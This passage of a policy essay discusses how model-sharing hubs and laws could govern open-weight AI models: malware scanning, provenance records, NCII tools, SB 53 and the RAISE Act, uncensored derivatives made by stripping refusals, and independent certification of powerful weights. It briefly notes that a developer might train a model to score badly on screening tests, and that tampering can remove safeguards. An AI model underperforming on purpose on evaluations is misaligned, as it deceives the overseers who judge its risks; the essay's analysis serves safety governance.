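A legal duty to scan for malicious code would change little at Hugging Face or npm, which already want to find it, but some other hubs do far less. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) compared model-sharing platforms and found comprehensive automated scanning only at Hugging Face. The Chinese hub ModelScope also lets anyone upload but has no comparable scans. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that PyTorch Hub runs whatever Python code a repository contains and leaves the risk to the user. A law could require every hub to scan uploads and block confirmed malware. If a scanner wrongly flags a file of ordinary weights, the developer can usually convert it to safetensors and upload it again the same day.

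Provenance for an AI-generated image means a hidden label of the kind California's AB 853 will soon require, while for a model it means a record of what the developer made it from. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" for each model's page, covering the model's ancestry, how developers trained it to behave safely, and how it performed in safety tests. A hub could refuse to publish a page until the uploader fills in the ancestry field.

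Some uploaders would lie, but comparing weights could expose them, and staff could remove a model for a false entry without arguing about how dangerous the model is. Hubs should check for hidden labels in Spaces first, because visitors cannot edit the code there.

### Tools built for NCII

The case for a new legal duty is strongest for tools built to create NCII. Hubs have little to lose by ignoring victims, and a general image editor could serve almost all of these tools' lawful uses.

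Kamachee and colleagues conclude that hubs amplify the harm if they do not look for these models themselves. Gorwa and Veale had already suggested that hubs scan model pages for keywords, build classifiers that flag models for review, and hire "red team" staff to hunt for harmful ones. Wang and colleagues also want hubs to investigate referral links and payment channels that recur across pages, because one business may be behind many uploads. They want hubs to put safeguards in the services that run models for visitors, instead of relying on whatever safeguards the developers kept.

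The law should require a hub to search for tools that make fake nudes, test models and act on what it finds. If the law instead penalised the hub for every such tool on its site, the hub's easiest response would be to delete any model that can draw a human body. Hubs would still make mistakes under the milder duty, but wrongly removing an artist's lawful model is easier to put right than missing a tool that makes fake nudes, because the artist can appeal and get the model back, while a woman can't recall fake nudes of herself.

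### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report by the time they release it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the report must include the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. Publishing weights counts as a release because SB 53 covers making a model available for copying or modification.

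Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. For each new model, these developers must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

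New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same two tiers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

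Neither law imposes duties on hubs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts other people's models is not a frontier developer. But a hub could ask anyone uploading a new base model whether training took more than 10^26 operations, whether the company's revenue exceeds $500 million, and for links to the company's documents. Staff would open the links and confirm that the report concerns that model. If the New York department publishes its filings, staff could also look for the developer's name there. They would not have to judge the content of the documents, just as a Chinese app reviewer doesn't when checking a registration number.

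This check is easy but catches few models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would need 9.6 × 10^25 operations and fall below the threshold in both laws. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token and need far less computation. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, used 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

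Ansari describes other ways around a limit on training compute, such as reusing parts of existing models or letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The laws also do not cover someone who only uncensors a frontier model, because that person did not train one.

California can sue a large American company that publishes nothing, so it hardly needs a hub's help. A hub's refusal to host a model would matter more for a foreign laboratory with no American assets. The hub should give notice and a deadline before removing anything, since most disputes would be about whether the law covers the model.

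### Derivatives stripped of safeguards

A ban on uncensored models would be hard to enforce because people make so many of them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 copies that others had compressed to run on ordinary computers. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the uploads and nobody measured its error rate. Producers made about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when the program Heretic reduced the work to a single command, and about 338 a month after that.

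10a Labs is right that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce availability if a hub deletes one page at a time, because the copies are under other accounts. But Hugging Face hosted all 8,164 copies and could have traced and removed them together. Three accounts had published 52 percent of them, and one of these, Triangle104, has since disappeared from the hub, along with its models.

Banning the other two accounts would have greater downsides. Only 6 percent of the models from RichardErkhov, a student who repackages models in bulk, were uncensored, so banning that account would also remove more than 24,000 other models. Many programmers could also still get uncensored models elsewhere. Of 1,643 applications on GitHub that used them, 43 percent mentioned Ollama, a program with its own catalogue of models, while 14 percent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. 10a Labs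 judged a quarter of the applications explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, so a ban would mostly affect ambiguous projects.

Hugging Face does little about uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 16.5 percent of those it identified carried the hub's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. The hub could label the rest, keep all uncensored models out of its rankings, and remove those whose pages advertise criminal uses. Removing every uncensored version of a model makes sense only if the underlying model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, and someone has to test whether it is.

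### A certificate for powerful weights

Developers have an incentive to test their own models too leniently for dangerous capabilities, and a hub's moderators lack the expertise, in virology for example, to judge the results. Suppose a law therefore required a hub to have an independent evaluator's certificate before listing weights above a set capability level, and a company wanted to release a model with 600 billion parameters.

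The hub first needs a quick way to tell whether a model requires a certificate. It could run a few hours of standard tests in programming, biology and computer security, with a cut-off that nearly all uploads would fall below. The company uploading a model might train it to do badly on the tests, so the company should also have to declare its own best results and face a penalty for lying.

An evaluator would then measure specific dangers, such as how often the model writes a working attack on a known browser flaw, or how much it helps a biology student plan work with a dangerous virus. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that realistic tests must include tampering. The evaluator would remove the model's refusals, train it further on harmful material and test it again. Enough further training can defeat any safeguard,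 so the certificate should state how much training the evaluator tried.

Models should have to meet an absolute safety standard. If a model only had to be about as safe as the weights already in circulation, each release could be slightly more dangerous than the last.

Hugging Face should not be the certifier, because its future owner, NVIDIA, publishes models there. If a company seeking certification chose and paid its own evaluator, it could shop for a lenient one, as issuers of securities did with credit-rating agencies. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could instead accredit several evaluators and assign one to each applicant at random. All applicants could contribute to a fund that pays the evaluators.

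The American government could not easily set this up now. K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or distributing models. However, the order binds federal agencies but not Congress, and hubs could adopt certificates voluntarily.

This certificate could extend to altered versions of a model, unlike a pass on an ordinary safety test, because the evaluator has already tried the obvious alterations. Quantized copies, ordinary fine-tuned versions and even uncensored versions would inherit the certificate once the hub had confirmed that they derived from the certified model. A derivative would lose it if its developer had trained it on hazardous material, such as virology data, or if it scored well above the original model on the hub's quick tests.

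The hub would need to trace models through several generations of changes. Longpre and colleagues found that 7 percent of downloads go to models that developers have altered at least twice.

A hub could provisionally list the models it already hosts for a year while evaluators assess the most capable ones. Permanently exempting these models would reward developers who released them before the law took effect, and removing them all at once would break products that depend on them.

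Many people would already have downloaded a popular model before a takedown at that point. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has over 3 million downloads a month.

If a model fails its evaluation, the company should be told why, get a second evaluator within a month, and then be able to appeal to a court. New weights should stay off the hub during the appeal, because the hub can list them later but cannot recover copies that people have already downloaded. Experts with security clearance would have to hear disputes about virus questions, because those questions should not be published.

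Speed also matters legally. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing scheme partly because it did not guarantee a prompt court decision. Judges who regard model weights as speech might apply the same standard to certificates.

If a model fails an American hub's safety requirements, its developer could still upload it to ModelScope or share it as a torrent. The American hub could use the file's hash to block re-uploads, but people could still download the model elsewhere. At four bits per parameter, a model with 600 billion parameters takes up 300 gigabytes of memory, so most people would have to rent machines to run it, and cloud providers could refuse to run it. This control doesn't work for models small enough to run on people's own computers, and those models keep getting more capable.

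| If the scheme lacked | The likely result |
|---|---|
| A threshold based on capability | Developers would stay just under a compute limit |
| Evaluators whom the developer cannot choose | The most lenient evaluator would get most of the work |
| Tests on altered copies | A model would pass because it refuses, and somebody would remove the refusals that day |
| Rules for derivatives | Every small alteration would need a certificate, or failed models would return as "derivatives" |
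| A rule for existing models | Equally dangerous older models would stay up |
| Prompt appeals | A slow evaluator could ban a model by doing nothing |
| Cooperation from clouds and other hubs | Users would download the failed model elsewhere and rent a machine to run it |

### The American debate over open models

American officials have considered a cruder version of hub liability. In 2025 the White House discussed an executive order that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department also considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. Other officials stopped both plans because they worried about stifling innovation.

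The plans resurfaced in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was nearly as good as the American models and cheaper. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare. But the administration also defended open-weight models in general. It complained that Moonshot had used distillation, training its model on the outputs of an Anthropic model (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

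Opponents of restrictions supported the industry letter that Hugging Face and NVIDIA had signed. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, disagreed. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in the most advanced models. The International Center for Law & Economics replies in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself later signed the industry letter.

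In August the administration exempted open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the models it covers among the unknowns. By mid-October, the administration had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes limits on government purchasing instead.

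### Arguments about relying on platforms

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes the fullest case for using platforms to enforce safety requirements. He would ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, all of which are subject to American law. There are only a few such companies, they already have rules and staff, and they can take down a page in minutes, while a lawsuit against an uploader may take years.

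The most common objection to banning a model is that release is irreversible. Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, says that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy answers that laws against guns and child abuse material also fail to stop every criminal but still reduce harm, and that ordinary users would not follow a banned model onto the dark web. He is probably right about ordinary users, but a foreign intelligence service needs only one copy. Irreversibility is a good reason to check powerful weights before the first upload, when a refusal can still keep them from spreading.

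Foreign hubs are a harder problem. Chinese models account for 41 percent of Hugging Face's downloads (Stan, *Hugging Face CEO*, 2026), and *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that meaningful traffic can flow through ModelScope, a Chinese hub. If American rules became too strict, Chinese developers could publish their models at home and keep many of their users.

MacCarthy hopes that the two countries will cooperate on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. This may be more plausible than it sounds, because Xi Jinping called in July for "security and controllability" as well as openness. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) argues that China has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

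Hubs also have little incentive to be strict, and ownership by a chip maker will not give Hugging Face more. Relying on certificates from an outside body would partly solve this, because the hub itself would decide very little.

Researchers would lose something under any of these schemes. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers cannot control weights after release, but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside testers find more faults than one company does. An article in Just Security objects that export controls would force developers to check downloaders' identities, which would remove what is essential to open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse.

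Requiring a certificate only for a few very capable models would leave nearly all research unaffected. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also look for a middle course in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, through better technical safeguards and new standards.

Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, objects to giving companies such power over speech. If a legislature set the threshold and courts heard appeals, companies would have less of that power, but the government would have more. People who remember that Apple removed ICEBlock after the Justice Department demanded it may not consider this an improvement.

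### Developers, cloud providers and users

Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data before anyone has a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe one team that did this for hazardous biology at less than 1 percent of the cost of training, although it also discarded many harmless documents. Another group tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Filtering may be even less suitable for hacking knowledge, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers.

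A developer can also offer a model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights, and watch for misuse that it can still stop. Hubs must still deal with developers who skip these measures and with derivatives that restore the missing knowledge.

Companies that run models for customers can switch the models off. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

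*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models are vulnerable too, since researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. But OpenAI can inspect what customers submit to that service and close their accounts.

Cloud providers could check who rents large numbers of processors and keep records. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control models while they run and found commercial technology in use for 15, but none was adequate against a state with its own machines.

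They also miss models that run at home. In the collection that 10a Labs assembled, 41 percent of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop. For these models, the operator of a hub or of a catalogue such as Ollama's is the last business that can refuse to supply the file.

Prosecuting users who break the law leaves lawful use untouched, which no other approach does as well. It works when the victim knows the offender, as a teacher might if a pupil shared fake nudes of her from his own account. It works badly against strangers abroad and comes too late to prevent an attack that kills thousands. A hub can make prosecution easier by keeping records of who uploaded an add-on and when, which police can request with a warrant.
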